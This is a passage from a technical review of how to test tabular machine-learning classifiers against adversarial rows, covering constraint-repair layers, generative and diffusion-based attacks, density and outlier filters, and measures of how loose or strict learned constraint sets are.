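The researchers prove that every repaired row satisfies the rules if the rules don't contradict one another, and that rows that already satisfied them don't change. In the experiments, the violation rate fell to zero for all generators and datasets. The layer rarely added more than 0.03 seconds to the time needed for 1,000 rows.

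The repaired rows satisfied the rules but were still easy to distinguish from real ones. Stoian and colleagues trained classifiers to tell generated rows from real ones and measured their performance with the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect detector. For CTGAN, the score fell from 0.902 to 0.894 when the layer was part of training, and it stayed above 0.86 for every generator.

A tester without written rules still needs a source of inequalities to give the layer. The tester could first learn bounds on weighted sums, as Fariha and colleagues do, because these have the form the layer requires. However, the layer would enforce mistaken bounds as strictly as correct ones.

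### Generators trained to attack

The latent attack runs a separate search for each row. Dyrmishi, Stoian and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Generative Models as an Adversarial Attack Strategy for Tabular Machine Learning*, instead train the generator to produce adversarial rows. The trained generator needs only one pass per row. Earlier attacks of this kind on malware and intrusion detectors kept rows realistic by changing only features that do not affect how the program or traffic works, which rules out many possible attacks.

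The 2024 experiments adapt WGAN, TableGAN, CTGAN and TVAE. The generator receives a real row in place of random noise and returns a changed version. Its training loss is

L_gen − α · L_adv + β · L_pert

L_gen is the generator's usual loss, which rewards realistic rows. L_adv is the attacked classifier's error with a minus sign, because the attacker wants that error to be large. L_pert is the size of the change. The researchers add the constraint layer either during training or only afterwards, when the generator produces rows. They extend the layer to handle some if-then rules as well.

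A row counts as a success only if it changes the prediction, satisfies the known rules and stays close to the original. The paper gives the distance limit as 0.05 in one place and 0.5 in another, so anyone repeating the experiment should check the published code. The table shows the results for WGAN, the most successful of the four generators, against a neural network called TorchRLN. MOEVA is an existing attack that uses a genetic algorithm and accounts for the rules.

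| Dataset | Error on unchanged rows | WGAN | Layer after training | Layer during training | MOEVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | 4% | 73% | 73% | 52% | 86% |
| WiDS | 19% | 3% | 7% | 17% | 45% |
| Heloc | 28% | 31% | 93% | 46% | 99% |
| FSP | 24% | 30% | 70% | 73% | 92% |

The first column of results shows the model's error rate without any attack, which is a necessary baseline. On WiDS, the model mislabels 19% of rows before any attack, but the plain generator succeeds on only 3%, because it changes rows the model already mislabeled into rows that break a rule or lie too far from the original. Returning every row unchanged would have scored better. The other three generators seldom did much better than the baseline on any dataset.

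On Heloc, adding the layer after training raised success from 31% to 93%, so most of the plain generator's rows must have failed because they were invalid or too distant, and the repaired versions could still fool the classifier. Across all generators, models and datasets, the layer improved the result in 38 of 48 cases when added after training and in 37 when used during training. On URL, however, using it during training lowered WGAN's success from 73% to 52%.

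MOEVA beat the best version of WGAN in all 12 dataset-model pairs, so a tester who has the rules has little reason to train a generator unless speed matters. WGAN took at most 25 minutes to train and then produced its rows in a fraction of a second. The paper doesn't report times for MOEVA or the other existing attacks on the same machine. Training also takes a lot of data, which Dyrmishi and colleagues identify in their systematic review as the main drawback of attacks that learn to generate rows.

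### Diffusion models and learned causes

Recent work often uses diffusion models. Training adds a known amount of random noise to each row, and a network learns to predict that noise. To produce a row, the model starts from a noisy one and removes the predicted noise in many small steps. An attacker can use a classifier's gradient to steer these steps toward a row that the classifier gives a chosen label.

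*Tabular Diffusion based Actionable Counterfactual Explanations for Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) adds noise to a real row and then removes it under such guidance, with separate noise processes for numbers and categories. It aims to explain a decision by showing what change would have reversed it, but an attacker needs the same kind of row. *Diff-DDoS* (2026) uses guided diffusion to create difficult examples of attacks on a 5G network and retrains a detector on them. It models only three summary features, so it is weak evidence about tables with dozens of related columns. *NetDiffuser* (2026) also attacks intrusion detectors with a diffusion model, and identifies and enforces the constraints of network traffic separately.

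Dogoulis, Bernier and colleagues (2025) present a method called CARDIFF in *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories*. It alternates ordinary PGD steps, which push a row towards a wrong label, with denoising steps, which pull it back towards the data. After each denoising step, it also moves the row in the direction that most reduces its violation of the known rules. They tested it on the LCLD loan data with six rules and measured violation as the sum of squared errors in those rules. CPGD and CAPGD are versions of PGD designed for constrained tables.

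| Attack | Accuracy left after the attack | Rule violation |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.6% | 29.9 |
| CPGD | 51.4% | 14.3 |
| CAPGD | 30.8% | 157.8 |
| CARDIFF | 39.8% | 1.8 |

CARDIFF did more damage than PGD and violated the rules much less, but it still violated them. If the reported violation of 1.8 is an average over rows, it could mean that one row in 100 violates a rule by about 13.6 while the others are valid, or that every row violates one by about 1.4. A tester needs to know the share of rows that satisfy all the rules, which the paper doesn't give. The method also needs the rules as smooth formulas, so a rule like "SSH needs TCP" would have to be approximated. Because the rules guide the search directly, the experiment can't show how well the diffusion model alone would have followed them.

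In *Ripple Perturbations Through Structure*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection to generative attacks, arguing that a VAE learns which values occur together but not which depend on which, and so produces rows that are likely but inconsistent. If a person's income changes, for instance, their tax bracket should change accordingly. Their attack, LCSA, learns a directed graph of the columns, along with networks that predict each column from the columns that point to it. When the attack changes one column, it recomputes the predictions for the columns that depend on it and adds the change in each prediction to that column's original value.

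In the debt example, suppose the network has learned that loan debt and card debt determine the total, but always predicts 30 euros too much. If the attack adds 100 euros to the loan debt, the prediction also rises by 100, so the constant error cancels out and a total of 1,200 euros correctly becomes 1,300. This is an advantage over a decoder, which would have passed the error on to the new row. But the attack may also change the total directly, within limits on the size of the changes and on how improbable the row may become. Neither limit requires the total to equal the sum of the two debts.

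LCSA outperformed the attacks it was compared with in 45 of 50 experimental settings. However, its graph is only an estimate, because the data often fit several directions of dependence equally well. A wrong arrow makes the attack adjust columns that should have stayed the same. Since the true dependencies in real tables are unknown, the researchers included three artificial datasets where they are known.

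### Categories that disappear

A generator can also be too strict, producing only some of the kinds of row in the data. GANs are known for this problem, called mode collapse. When He and colleagues compared how well their VAE and a GAN reconstructed rows from Adult, the GAN reproduced 11.6% of categories correctly, against 98.6% for the VAE. They attribute this partly to mode collapse and partly to the GAN's training, which doesn't reward it for returning the row it started from. They didn't test the GAN as an attack.

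A VAE can lose rare categories too, because its decoder always picks the most probable one. Suppose 2% of DNS lookups in a table run over TCP and the rest over UDP. If the latent vector doesn't record the protocol clearly, the decoder may give TCP a probability of only 30% even for rows that use it. It then returns UDP every time, and no small shift in the latent vector produces a DNS lookup over TCP. The tester would therefore miss any weakness to such lookups, which an attacker could still send.

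The average share of correct categories hides this loss. In the example, the decoder would still get the protocol right for 98% of lookups. A tester should therefore compute, for each category, the share of its rows that keep that category after decoding. If this share is close to zero for a category that attackers can use, the tester can train on extra copies of those rows or attack them directly without the generator.

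## Testing whether a row is likely under the data

A generative model limits which rows an attack can produce, but a tester may also need to judge rows from attacks that do not use one. Outlier scores measure how unusual a row is compared with the training data. Once the tester picks a threshold, the rows that pass it form a learned constraint set, like the rows that satisfy a list of mined rules.

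### Mahalanobis distance

*Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) proposes Mahalanobis distance to measure how far an adversarial row deviates from the data. It is the distance from the mean, adjusted for how much each column varies and how the columns vary together:

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here μ is the mean row and Σ is the covariance matrix. Suppose a table holds income and loan size, both rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. A person one standard deviation above the mean on both has D² = 1.05. A person with the same income but a loan one standard deviation below the mean has D² = 20, although both people are the same Euclidean distance from the mean.

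If the rows follow a normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per column. With two columns, 95% of rows have D² below 5.99, so a cutoff of 5.99 accepts the first person and rejects the second.

This distance works badly for categories, which are usually encoded as one-hot columns. If a share p of the rows belongs to a category, each of those rows has a D² of at least (1 − p)/p, whatever the other columns contain. For a category with 2% of the rows, that minimum is 49. With 16 columns the 95% cutoff is 26.3, so the test rejects every row in any category with less than about 3.7% of the rows.

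Exact relations between columns cause a different problem, because they leave Σ without an inverse. If total debt always equals the sum of its parts, one weighted sum of the columns has no variance. One-hot columns cause the same problem because they always add up to 1. In *Towards Generating Adversarial Examples on Mixed-type Data*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) avoid this by keeping only the directions in which the data varies most. But Fariha and colleagues found the strongest constraints in the directions with the least variance. When those directions are dropped, the part of a change that breaks the debt equation adds nothing to the distance.

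Estimating the covariance matrix also requires enough data. Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc, in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, criticise the use of this distance on image networks because researchers estimate the covariance matrix from too few observations. Wide tables can have the same problem. If a tester estimates μ and Σ from 200 normally distributed rows with 86 columns, a new valid row has an average D² of about 154, while the 95% cutoff is 109, so the test would reject most real rows. With 8,000 training rows, the average falls to 87 and the problem disappears.

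### Neighbours, kernels and flows

A nearest-neighbour score is the distance from a row to its k-th closest training row. For tables with both numerical and categorical columns, a common distance measure divides each numerical difference by the column's range and counts a mismatch between categories as 1. Changing a person's occupation then adds as much distance as changing their age from the lowest in the table to the highest.

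The local outlier factor compares a row's distance from its neighbours with the distances among those neighbours. Suppose the rows in one cluster lie about 0.1 apart and those in another about 0.5 apart. A new row 0.5 from the dense cluster scores about 5, which marks it as an outlier, but one 0.5 from the sparse cluster scores about 1, which is normal. The method suits tables that mix common and rare kinds of record.

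Kernel density estimation places a small bump, called a kernel, on every training row and adds the bumps up. The tester chooses the width of the bumps, and with wider bumps, more of the space between rows counts as likely. Categorical columns need a different kernel, such as one that gives a weight of 0.9 to the same category and divides the remaining 0.1 among the others. With dozens of columns, almost every training row is far from any new row, so the estimate depends heavily on the chosen width.

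A normalising flow is a neural network f that turns rows into standard normal noise and can be run backwards. Because f is invertible, it gives an exact density:

log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The first term is the noise density at the point f maps the row to, and the second corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around the row. For example, if the only column is age and f(x) = (x − 40)/10, an age of 50 maps to 1, where the standard normal density is 0.242. The correction divides this by 10, which gives a density of 0.024 per year of age.

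Flows need continuous inputs. If a category is encoded as a whole number, the flow can increase the likelihood it assigns to the data without limit by concentrating density on that number. Testers therefore add random noise to the codes or train a separate flow on the numerical columns for each combination of categories. The second option is only practical when there are few combinations.

### Filter, penalty and hard limit

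The simplest use of a score is to filter rows after the attack has finished. Xu and colleagues estimate the density of clean rows with kernels and flag any row whose density is below the 10th percentile. An attack succeeds only if the classifier labelled the original row correctly but mislabels the changed one, and the filter does not flag the changed row.

A filter can discard most of what an attack produces, so Xu and colleagues also use a score as a penalty during the search. Their attack maximises

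L(F(x′), y) − λ (x′ − x)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x′ − x)

where L is the error of the classifier F and λ is the weight of the penalty. The distance runs from the original row x instead of from the mean, since a row that starts among ordinary rows and moves a short way should stay among them. They tested it on card transactions, loan applications and advertising clicks. With λ = 6, most adversarial rows were about as likely under the kernel estimate as clean test rows, and with λ = 0 they were much less likely. The penalty and the filter use different scores, so this is better evidence than a test in which the attack is judged by the score it was minimising.

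Both ideas appeared earlier in research on counterfactual explanations, which describe what change would have reversed a decision, such as the rejection of a loan application. *DACE* (Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues, 2020) searches for such changes using a cost function that combines Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor. *Convex Density Constraints for Computing Plausible Counterfactual Explanations* (Artelt and Hammer, 2020) requires the suggested row to reach a minimum density. Avoiding unlikely rows matters more here than in adversarial testing, because applicants can't use advice that almost nobody could follow, while an attacker can succeed with a single unusual row.

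Zhou and colleagues combine a penalty, a hard limit and a final filter. They score a row by adding up −log p for each column, given the columns that point to it in their learned graph. The attack first looks only for a wrong label. It then adds a penalty that grows for as long as the row breaks the limit, and at the end it discards any row that still breaks it. The limit applies to the increase in the score S:

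S(x′) − S(x) ≤ γ

In the main experiments, γ is the median score of the training rows, so a row that starts at the median can end at twice the median. If the table had 20 independent, normally distributed columns, such a row would be more unusual than about 99% of the training rows. A tester who wants adversarial rows to be as ordinary as real ones should limit S(x′) itself.

### The threshold fixes the strictness

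A 95% cut rejects about 5% of real rows if the model fits the data, so the threshold determines how far the constraint set falls short of complete. The chi-squared cut assumes that rows are normally distributed, which is never true of tables with categories. It is safer to score a few thousand real rows that were not used to fit the model and set the cut at the 95th percentile of their scores. This rejects close to 5% of new rows from the same source, however badly the model fits. The rows must be held out because a model can make its own training rows look likely, as a kernel estimate does by putting a bump on each one.

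The 5% rejection rate is an average over the table, and most of the rejected rows usually come from rare groups. If 2% of bank clients are students with unusual combinations of age and income, a threshold that accepts 95% of rows can reject all of these students and another 3% of clients. A tester should compute the rejection rate for each category that an attacker might use.

The threshold's effect also depends on what else limits the attack. On phishing data, Zhou and colleagues varied both γ and the largest distance a row may move, and the distance limit had the larger effect. With the distance limit at 0.5, raising γ from the 10th to the 50th percentile lowered the classifier's accuracy under attack from 14.5% to 10.0%. With γ at the 50th percentile, cutting the distance limit from 0.5 to 0.1 raised the accuracy from 10.0% to 48.2%. These figures are only a rough guide because they come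 from a chart that disagrees with the paper's text. For the tightest setting, the chart shows 62.1% and the text gives 25.4%.

### In-distribution success

He and colleagues built a measure of this kind for the latent attack in the previous section. They compute the Mahalanobis distance of the shifted latent vector from the latent vectors of the training data, and flag the row as an outlier if the distance exceeds a 95% cut. The in-distribution success rate is then

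attack success × (1 − outlier rate)

On Adult, 51.0% success and 16.5% outliers give 42.6%. The table shows the results against the multilayer perceptron, with PGD for comparison.

| Dataset | Columns | PGD: outliers | PGD: in-distribution success | Latent attack: outliers | Latent attack: in-distribution success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 12 | 78.2% | 20.8% | 16.5% | 42.6% |
| Phishing | 86 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 17.8% | 80.6% |
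| PenDigits | 16 | 0.5% | 85.0% | 5.5% | 85.8% |
| German credit | 19 | 21.3% | 70.4% | 0.0% | 9.4% |
| Electricity | 8 | 0.0% | 62.6% | 3.0% | 77.8% |
| Covertype | 54 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 36.1% | 56.7% |

The filter reverses the ranking on Adult, where PGD fooled the model on 95.8% of rows before filtering. On German credit, PGD still ranks far ahead after filtering.

The printed formula for the outlier rate appears to be wrong, though the published results appear to be right, so anyone reusing the measure should check the formula. It averages over all attacked rows. Multiplying that average by the success rate would be correct only if successful and failed rows were equally likely to be outliers. On Adult, the true share of attacked rows that succeed without being outliers could then be anywhere from 34.5% to 51.0%. But the published outlier rate of 16.5% can't be a share of all 500 attacked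 rows, because that would be 82.5 rows. It does match 42 of the 255 successful rows, which leaves 213 successes that aren't outliers, or 42.6% of all attacked rows.

The cutoff is less clear, because the printed formula compares the distance D with a chi-squared quantile, although D² follows the chi-squared distribution, not D. Adult's latent vectors have 16 dimensions, for which the quantile is 26.3, so the matching cutoff for D is its square root, 5.13. A cutoff of D = 26.3 would correspond to D² = 692, which practically no real row would exceed if the latent vectors were normally distributed.

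One result suggests that He and colleagues may have used the looser cutoff, D = 26.3. PGD fooled the perceptron on 313 Electricity rows, and none counted as an outlier. A correct 95% cutoff would flag about 16 of 313 ordinary rows, so zero is surprising unless the latent vectors are far from normally distributed. The released code should show which cutoff it applies. A tester can also run the code on unattacked test rows and check whether it flags about 5% of them.

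### An autoencoder that judges its own rows

He and colleagues measure distance in the latent space of the same autoencoder that generated the adversarial rows. This favours their attack, which already penalises long shifts in that space. They also measure the distance for the vector z + δ rather than for the row decoded from it, so the result is the same whether the decoder returns a valid or an impossible combination of categories. A fairer test would encode the decoded row again, and a better one would use a model not used in the attack.

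Zhou and colleagues ran a test of the second kind. They trained an isolation forest, a detector that splits the data at random points and treats rows that end up alone after a few splits as outliers. They then counted how many successful adversarial rows it flagged, across five classifiers:

| Dataset | PGD | Latent attack | Zhou and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| URL (phishing) | 70.2% | 48.1% | 19.4% |
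| LCLD (loans) | 58.1% | 59.4% | 10.3% |
| CTU (botnet traffic) | 98.3% | 79.8% | 52.9% |
| WiDS (hospital patients) | 90.4% | 92.7% | 33.7% |
| Malware | 75.4% | 55.3% | 23.2% |

He and colleagues' own measure flagged between 8% and 18% of the latent attack's successes on their phishing data. The independent detector flagged 48% on the URL data, which comes from the same collection of web pages. On the loan and hospital data, the latent attack was slightly easier to detect than PGD, which isn't designed to follow the data distribution. The two papers used different classifiers and limits, so the gap is approximate, but it is wide enough to doubt that a short distance in the attack's own latent space is a good sign that a row will pass an independent detector.

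These rates also need to be compared with a baseline, the share of original rows from the same class that the detector flags. Zhou and colleagues trained the detector on "benign" rows. If that means legitimate pages rather than all unattacked pages, the detector would flag many phishing pages before anyone changed them.

Outlier rates also depend heavily on the size of the change. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every column once, by a fixed step, in whichever direction increases the classifier's error. He and colleagues used a step of 0.5 on every dataset. By their measure, 0% of the successful rows were outliers on Electricity and 100% on Phishing, for all three classifiers. A step of 0.5 in each column has a total length of 1.4 with eight columns and 4.6 with 86. Phishing also has 29 categorical columns, while Electricity has one. Most of the difference probably comes from the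 datasets and the size of the step. To compare two attacks fairly, a tester would have to vary the step on each dataset and compare outlier rates where the attacks have equal success rates.

### Why density can mislead

A density depends on the scale of the columns. Suppose the density of card payments is 0.01 per euro at 10 euros and 0.0002 per euro at 1,000 euros, so the smaller payment looks 50 times as likely. If the tester replaces amounts with their logarithms, as analysts often do with money, each density is multiplied by the amount. The densities become 0.1 and 0.2, and the larger payment now looks twice as likely. A threshold on the density would therefore reject different rows depending on the scale.

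Le Lan and Dinh (2021) make this argument in general form in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. An invertible transformation of the columns can reorder the densities almost arbitrarily, so even a perfect density model doesn't determine which rows are outliers. Changing units from euros to cents doesn't affect Mahalanobis distance or the ranking by density, but it makes the money column dominate a nearest-neighbour score unless the tester rescales the columns.

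Typical rows also need not have the highest density. If 16 columns are independent and standard normal, the density peaks where every column equals its mean, yet only about one row in 900 lies within 2 of that point, and most lie about 4 away. A row made of averages therefore passes any minimum-density threshold, and a penalty on distance from the mean pulls adversarial rows towards the mean. A tester can guard against this by also rejecting rows whose density is suspiciously high.

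Trained models add their own errors. Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles assigned higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to the photographs they were trained on. That result concerns images, and the smaller models used for tables may behave differently.

Zhou and colleagues tested this more directly on tables. They generated datasets of four columns from known equations, such as "the second column is twice the first, plus a little noise", and measured how far adversarial rows departed from those equations. On the simplest dataset, the departure was 1.42 for PGD and 1.28 for the latent attack, so staying close to the data in latent space hardly helped. It was 0.14 for their own attack, which limits the likelihood of each column given the others. This suggests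 that what a density model represents matters more than whether a test includes one. However, the test suits their method, because they generated the data from the kind of graph that the method learns.

### Should an unlikely row count as a success?

An unlikely but valid row that fools the model should count as a successful attack if the deployed system has no outlier filter, because the system will act on the wrong label. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) requires a row to satisfy the known rules and stay within a fixed distance of the original, but not to pass a density test. Its gradient attack, CAPGD, cut the accuracy of one phishing classifier from 93.6% to 10.9%. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the isolation forest flagged 61.4% of CAPGD's successful phishing rows. A team that discarded those rows but ran no such detector in production would be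 ignoring most of these successful attacks.

If the system has a filter, a row it flags should not count, because the classifier's label never takes effect. Such filters are easy to obtain. Alibi Detect's *Mahalanobis outlier detection on KDD Cup '99 dataset* demonstrates one for network connections, and Seldon's *VAE outlier detection for income prediction* flags people whose records an autoencoder reconstructs badly. People can also act as a filter. Simonetto and colleagues limit the size of the change partly because staff who check decisions by hand could stop conspicuous attacks.

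The second argument holds only for the filter the system uses, at the threshold it uses. A tester's own density model may flag rows that the deployed filter would pass. A probability that depends on a row's true label, like the one in Mathov and colleagues' definition of consistency, can't replace the filter's score, because the label is available to the tester but not to a deployed filter. Flagging a row also protects the system only if the row is then handled safely. For example, flagging an attack doesn't stop it if the network monitor lets through any traffic it leaves unclassified.

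The success rate does not measure how many ordinary rows a filter flags. At the threshold that Xu and colleagues use, a bank with 10,000 loan applications a day would refuse an automatic decision to about 1,000 ordinary applicants. Lowering the threshold would reduce that number but let more adversarial rows through. A test report should therefore give the success rate with and without the filter, along with the share of ordinary rows that the filter flags.

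The attack should also account for the filter. An attacker who expects a filter can fit a similar model to similar data and add its score as a penalty, as Xu and colleagues do. If the tester runs an attack that ignores the filter and then subtracts the flagged rows, the result applies only to an attacker who doesn't know about the filter.

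## Checking whether learned constraints are too loose or too strict

Any learned constraint set, whether mined rules or a density threshold, can reject valid rows and accept impossible ones. A tester should estimate how often each error happens before using the set to judge an attack. Ben-Tov and colleagues do this with held-out rows and a few reference rules that people wrote and believe to hold.

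### Two estimates and a combined score

The procedure has four steps:

1. Set aside part of the table at random (13% in their experiments) and learn the constraint set T from the rest.
2. Compute completeness C, the share of held-out rows that T accepts.
3. For every accepted row and every reference rule, make a copy that breaks the rule, by giving a feature a random value that contradicts it.
4. Compute soundness S, the share of these broken copies that T rejects.

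The copies start from accepted rows so that a rejection must result from the change and not from something T already objected to. The F1 score then combines the two estimates:

F1 = 2CS / (C + S)

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two values, so it stays close to the lower one. A constraint set that accepts everything has a soundness of zero, so its F1 score is also zero.

The 100 invented bank clients from the section on soft rules illustrate the calculation. Eighty had no earlier contact and have the outcome "unknown", and the other 20 had at least one earlier contact and have a known outcome. Suppose T contains only the rule "previous = 0 implies unknown", and the reference rule is that the outcome is unknown exactly when previous = 0. T accepts all 100 clients, so C is 100%. The tester breaks the reference rule by changing each client's outcome. T rejects the 80 copies with no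 earlier contact and a known outcome, but accepts the 20 with earlier contacts and an unknown outcome. S is therefore 80% and F1 is 88.9%.

Adding the false rule "previous = 1 implies failure" to T makes it wrongly reject the three clients whose single contact succeeded, so C falls to 97%. But T also rejects seven broken copies that it used to accept, those with one contact and an unknown outcome. It now rejects 87 of 97 broken copies, which raises S to 89.7%. As a result, the false rule improves F1 to 93.2%.

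Ben-Tov and colleagues compare completeness (C) to recall and soundness (S) to precision, the two quantities that an F1 score combines. The comparison with precision is misleading because precision would be the share of accepted rows that are valid, whereas S is the share of impossible rows that T rejects. To calculate precision from C and S, a tester also needs to know what share of the attack's rows are impossible. With C at 88.3% and S at 75.1%, about 78% of accepted rows are valid if half the attack's rows are impossible, but only 28% are valid if nine in ten are impossible.

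### Results on the bank data

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested four kinds of constraint set on 1,500 held-out bank clients. The last column of the table is C plus S minus 100 percentage points.

| Constraint set | Completeness | Soundness | F1 | C + S − 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51,000 clauses with k = 1 | 99.1% | 7.9% | 14.7% | 7.0 |
| 100 denial constraints, one partner each | 99.1% | 7.1% | 13.3% | 6.2 |
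| 5,000 denial constraints, one partner each | 88.3% | 75.1% | 81.2% | 63.4 |
| 7,000 denial constraints, 500 partners each | 14.4% | 100.0% | 25.2% | 14.4 |

The last column compares each set with random guessing. Rejecting rows by coin toss would give a C, S and F1 of about 50% each, and that F1 is higher than the F1 of three of these four sets. Random rejection always gives values of C and S that add up to about 100%, however many rows it rejects. By this measure, the clauses and the largest set carry some information, but much less than the 5,000 constraints.

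The clauses and the 100 denial constraints perform almost equally well. Both accept 99.1% of real rows, and the clauses catch slightly more violations. This experiment therefore doesn't show that denial constraints are better than clauses at the same strictness. The advantage of denial constraints is that a tester can rank them and keep as many as needed. Ben-Tov and colleagues chose the set of 5,000 because it had the highest F1 score on these data, so its 81.2% is slightly inflated.

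With the same settings, the chosen constraint sets rejected 4.6% of real held-out rows in the phishing data and 15.3% in Adult. The phishing rate is about ten times the 0.45% that Sheatsley and colleagues measured for their clauses, though the two groups split the data differently.

### How rejections add up

A row has to satisfy every rule in T, so rules that are almost always right can together reject a large part of the table. If n rules each reject a share p of valid rows, independently of one another, T accepts

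(1 − p)ⁿ

of the valid rows.

| Rules | Each rejects 1% | Each rejects 0.1% | Each rejects 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36.6% accepted | 90.5% | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 36.8% | 90.5% |
| 5,000 | practically none | 0.7% | 60.7% |

If 5,000 independent rules together accept 88.3% of valid rows, each rejects only about 0.0025% of them, or about one client in a training table of 39,000. A 1% tolerance is therefore a poor guide to how strict the whole set will be. The 5,000 bank constraints reject far fewer rows than the tolerance allows because ranking the rules and their partners removes most of the exceptions.

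Real rules are not independent, since an unusual client may break hundreds of them at once while an ordinary client breaks none. The largest set has 3.5 million rules (7,000 constraints with 500 partners each) and accepts 14.4% of valid rows. If its rules were independent, each would have to reject only 0.00006% of valid rows. That is about 45 times less than the 0.0025% for the set of 5,000 constraints, although the extra rules and partners rank lower and should make more mistakes. Many of these rules probably reject the same clients, which would explain the gap. The true average for the 5,000 constraints could thus be well above 0.0025%, but it can't be much below it, because their separate rejection rates must add up to at least the 11.7% that they reject together.

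A tester can find which rules cause the rejections by adding them in order of rank and counting the held-out rows that each one newly rejects. If a few rules cause most of the rejections, an expert can examine those. Deleting every rule that rejects a held-out row would raise completeness to 100% on those rows, but not on new ones, so the tester would need another sample to measure C again.

### Rules with little support

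Only rows that satisfy a rule's premise (its "if" part) can break the rule, so even a large table can contain very few rows that test it. In the invented bank table, only one client satisfies the premise of the rule "previous = 9 implies failure".

Suppose s independent rows satisfy a rule's premise and none of them breaks the rule. If the true share of exceptions is p, the chance of seeing none in s rows is (1 − p)ˢ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the share of exceptions, which is close to 3/s once s reaches about 30.

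| Rows that satisfy the premise | Upper bound on exceptions | Chance that a rule with 5% exceptions survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 10 | 26% | 60% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 21% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 0.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | practically none |

So even if 30 rows support a rule without exception, one valid row in eleven could still violate it. For a soft rule, the calculation must include the exceptions the miner found. With three exceptions among 300 rows, the observed exception rate is 1%, but the upper bound is about 2.6%.

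These bounds apply to a rule that someone chose before looking at the data. A miner tests millions of candidates and returns those with few exceptions, so it tends to return rules that fit the data by chance. Among 1,000 false rules with a true exception rate of 5% and 30 supporting rows each, about 215 would show no exceptions. The bank data have about 67 million candidate rules. If all of them had a 5% exception rate, each would need about 352 supporting rows before the expected number showing no exceptions fell below one. An upper bound that holds for all the candidates at once is about 21/s, seven times the bound for a single rule.

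The rows also have to be independent. Thirty network flows from one attacker's scan are closer to one observation than to thirty, because the same program produced them all.

Overly strict rules are hard to detect individually when few training rows support them. Suppose 30 of 39,000 training rows satisfy a rule's premise, and 5% of valid rows with that premise are exceptions. The rule then rejects 0.004% of all valid rows. A sample of 1,500 held-out rows contains about one row that satisfies the premise, and that row will probably obey the rule. But 5,000 such rules, if independent, would together reject 17.5% of valid rows, more than the 11.7% that the bank constraints reject. A minimum for s would remove these rules, but it would also remove true rules about rare cases.

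### Problems with the soundness estimate

The bank estimate is based on four reference rules, which Ben-Tov and colleagues credit to Deutch and Frost (2019). That paper, *Constraints-based explanations of classifications*, uses constraints to guide the search for an explanation of a classifier's decision. The middle column gives the share of the bank's clients who obey each rule.

| Reference rule | Clients who obey it | Could a valid row break it? |
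|---|---|---|
| No earlier contact implies an unknown outcome | 100.0% | No |
| The outcome is unknown exactly when there was no earlier contact | 100.0% | Perhaps, if nobody recorded the outcome |
| Students are single and at most 35 | 99.8% | Yes, a student aged 40 |
| Administrators have secondary education | 100.0% | Yes, an administrator with a degree |

Only the first clearly limits what can happen. When T rejects an administrator with a degree, the procedure counts this towards T's soundness, even though such a row could occur. The published 75.1% therefore partly reflects strictness. A related technical report by Deutch and Frost, *Explaining White-box Classifications to Data Scientists*, describes constraints as defining which changes are "reasonable" in a domain. A rule can serve that purpose without separating possible rows from impossible ones.

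The first two rules also overlap, since the first is one half of the second. A constraint set that caught every violation of these two and none of the others would have a soundness of 50%, but merging the two into one rule would lower that to 33%. With so few rules, a tester should report the rejection rate for each one, because an average of 75% could mean that T catches three quarters of every kind of violation or that it misses one kind completely.

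For the phishing data, Ben-Tov and colleagues wrote five reference rules themselves, and these overlap too. Under one rule, if all of a page's links are empty, none can lead to another site. This follows from another rule, that the share of empty links and the share of links to other sites add up to at most 1. About 0.1% of the pages break the rule about the sum, which suggests recording errors or a misunderstanding of how the features were computed. Another rule requires a page's web address to have more than twice as many characters as sensitive words. To break this rule for a 60-character address, the tester has to set the number of sensitive words to at least 30. A range limit on that number would catch this, even if T had learned no relation between the two features.

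### Random violations and small changes

Attacks usually make small changes, but the soundness test draws its invalid value at random from all the values that break the rule. Suppose ages run from 18 to 95, the rule is that students are at most 35, and T rejects only students over 60. If the tester draws an age from 36 to 95 for each student, T rejects 58% of the altered rows. But an attack that can change age by at most one thirtieth of its range can turn a 34-year-old student into a 36-year-old, and T accepts every row changed this way.

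The problem is worse for limits on sums. In the section on soft rules, nine boxes covered 90% of the area where a phishing page's two link shares exceed 1 in total. A test with violations spread evenly over that area would give a soundness of 90%. But the boxes catch only about 18% of pages that an attack pushes 0.02 over the limit. A more relevant estimate would use violations that break each rule by the smallest possible amount, or by amounts within the attack's budget, and would be reported next to the estimate for random violations.

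Random values can also inflate soundness because they are unusual. If the tester gives a client who was never contacted a random number of earlier contacts, and the column runs into the hundreds, most copies will have far more contacts than ordinary clients. T may reject them for this reason alone. The tester can check by making the same random change in rows where it breaks no rule, such as those of clients who already have earlier contacts and a known outcome. If T rejects 80% of the copies that break the rule and 60% of those that don't, most of its apparent soundness comes from rejecting unusual numbers. This check would be most useful for the set of 3.5 million constraints, which rejected every violation but also 85.6% of real clients.

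Ben-Tov and colleagues state that adding constraints can only increase soundness. This holds for soundness as defined, because an added constraint never makes T accept a row it rejected before. The estimate can still fall, because its starting rows change whenever T changes. In the invented bank table, the single rule "previous = 0 implies unknown" has an estimated soundness of 80%. Adding a rule that rejects every client with no earlier contact leaves only the other 20 clients as starting rows. T accepts all 20 of their broken copies, so the estimate drops to zero.

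### Using reference rules to choose the set

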